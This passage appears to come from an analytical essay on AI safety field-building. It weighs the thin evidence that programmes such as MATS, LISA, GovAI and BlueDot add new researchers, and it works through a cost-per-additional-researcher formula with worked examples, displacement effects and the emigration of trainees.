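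A bigger problem is that the team surveyed only people who had already entered the field or seemed likely to, so anyone who took a course and then went into banking is missing. If a group trained 100 people and one became a safety researcher, the survey could include a grateful response from that person and no responses from the other 99. Respondents were also describing their own past, sometimes to the foundation that paid for their training.

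Other programmes publish even less evidence on this question. GovAI had 74 people on its three-month fellowships in 2025 and says that alumni of its programmes went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and AISI. According to Fox, who helped found LISA, ARENA judges itself by criteria such as attracting good participants and teaching them the skills for safety work. A course can meet these criteria without adding anyone to the field, because good participants might have entered it anyway.

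LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* addresses what would have happened without its office. Henry Sleight writes that one round of MATS could not have happened without the office, and that a participant took a job with another organisation based there. But Sleight and the person who wrote ARENA's testimonial were both on LISA's advisory board when it announced the office, so they had a stake in its reputation.

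| Programme | Reported outcome | Sample | Follow-up | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes funded by Asya's team | 60 per cent named one among their four main influences | 329 people, surveyed in 2023 | One survey looking back | None |
| GovAI fellowships | Alumni joined a developer, the US Senate and AISI | 74 fellows in 2025 | — | — |
| MATS at LISA | One job and several new collaborations | One round of participants | — | None |
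| BlueDot courses | Attendance | About 2,500 participants in 2024 | — | — |

None of these results includes a comparison group of similar people who didn't get the training. BlueDot could use its own records to compare applicants who narrowly passed its selection with those who narrowly failed. If both groups had similar scores but a larger share of the accepted applicants were working in safety two years later, the course would probably be the reason.

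### The cost of one more researcher

A funder needs to know how much it costs to add a researcher to the field:

cost per additional researcher = programme cost / (number who entered the field − number who would have entered anyway)

LISA illustrates how much depends on the last number. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000 for the office. Suppose that this covers the whole cost of a period in which 40 of its users take their first safety job. The figure of 40 is invented for the example. If ten of them would have entered the field without LISA, the office added 30 researchers:

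£1,268,000 / (40 − 10) ≈ £42,000 each

If 35 would have entered anyway, it added only five:

£1,268,000 / (40 − 35) ≈ £254,000 each

The office costs the same and the same 40 people get jobs, but each additional researcher costs six times as much. Even £254,000 per additional researcher could be worth paying, because AISI spends roughly that much per member of staff in a single year and a new researcher may stay for a decade. The researcher's salary would be an additional cost.

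The formula leaves out some of what LISA does. The office may make established researchers more productive, and a programme can bring someone into the field years earlier than they would have entered it otherwise. One of the people Asya quotes thinks he would probably have reached AI governance anyway, but says a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. Under the formula, the programme gets no credit for him, but a funder could give it credit for the years it saved him.

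The formula can also overstate a programme's effect. If Apollo has one vacancy and hires a LISA trainee instead of an equally good applicant from Madrid, LISA counts one entrant but the field is no larger. This matters a lot when funding for jobs is scarce. Training adds researchers only if it fills vacancies that employers couldn't otherwise fill, or if the trainees start new organisations and raise new money.

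Asya believes that many recent recruits at places like Apollo, METR and AISI would do more good by founding or leading training programmes. She argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to enter the field has roughly doubled their own contribution. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told her that people who can do this should strongly consider it, but that he didn't know how many can. If experienced researchers are as scarce as the case for concentration assumes, taking them out of research would leave newcomers with fewer mentors. Asya's team also has an interest in the value of the work it funds, which includes LISA, MATS, BlueDot and many university groups.

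### When researchers leave

Ryan Kidd helped run an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland while doing a PhD in physics. He took an online safety course, joined the MATS pilot and went to a workshop in Berkeley, where he met many of his future colleagues. He has helped lead MATS since late 2022 and was also on LISA's founding team in London.

When he left, Queensland lost an organiser who might have trained others there, but he has since helped hundreds of newcomers to the field find mentors. London, another city he didn't come from, was one of the places that benefited. Nobody can know how much he would have achieved in Brisbane, but he would have had fewer experienced colleagues to learn from. His is also one of eight success stories Asya chose, and at least four of them include a workshop or programme in the Bay Area.

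Emigration raises the cost per researcher for funders who count only those who stay in the country. Suppose a national programme costs £400,000 and adds ten researchers to the field, six of whom move abroad. An international charity funding it would pay £40,000 per researcher, while a ministry that cares only about the four who stay would pay £100,000 for each. It therefore makes sense for international funders to pay for introductory courses in many countries, and for governments to spend more on jobs that give graduates a reason to stay.

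Some researchers can't move to a main hub. They may lack savings, have family to care for or hold a passport that makes a long stay in Britain or the United States very difficult. If they can't find a job in their own country, they may work outside AI safety, so a local post or a grant they can use there may add more to the field than another place on a course in London.

People can also come back, or move from a developer to a government, as several of AISI's senior staff did. They need a job to come back to, which a new institute like Germany's could offer once it has a budget.
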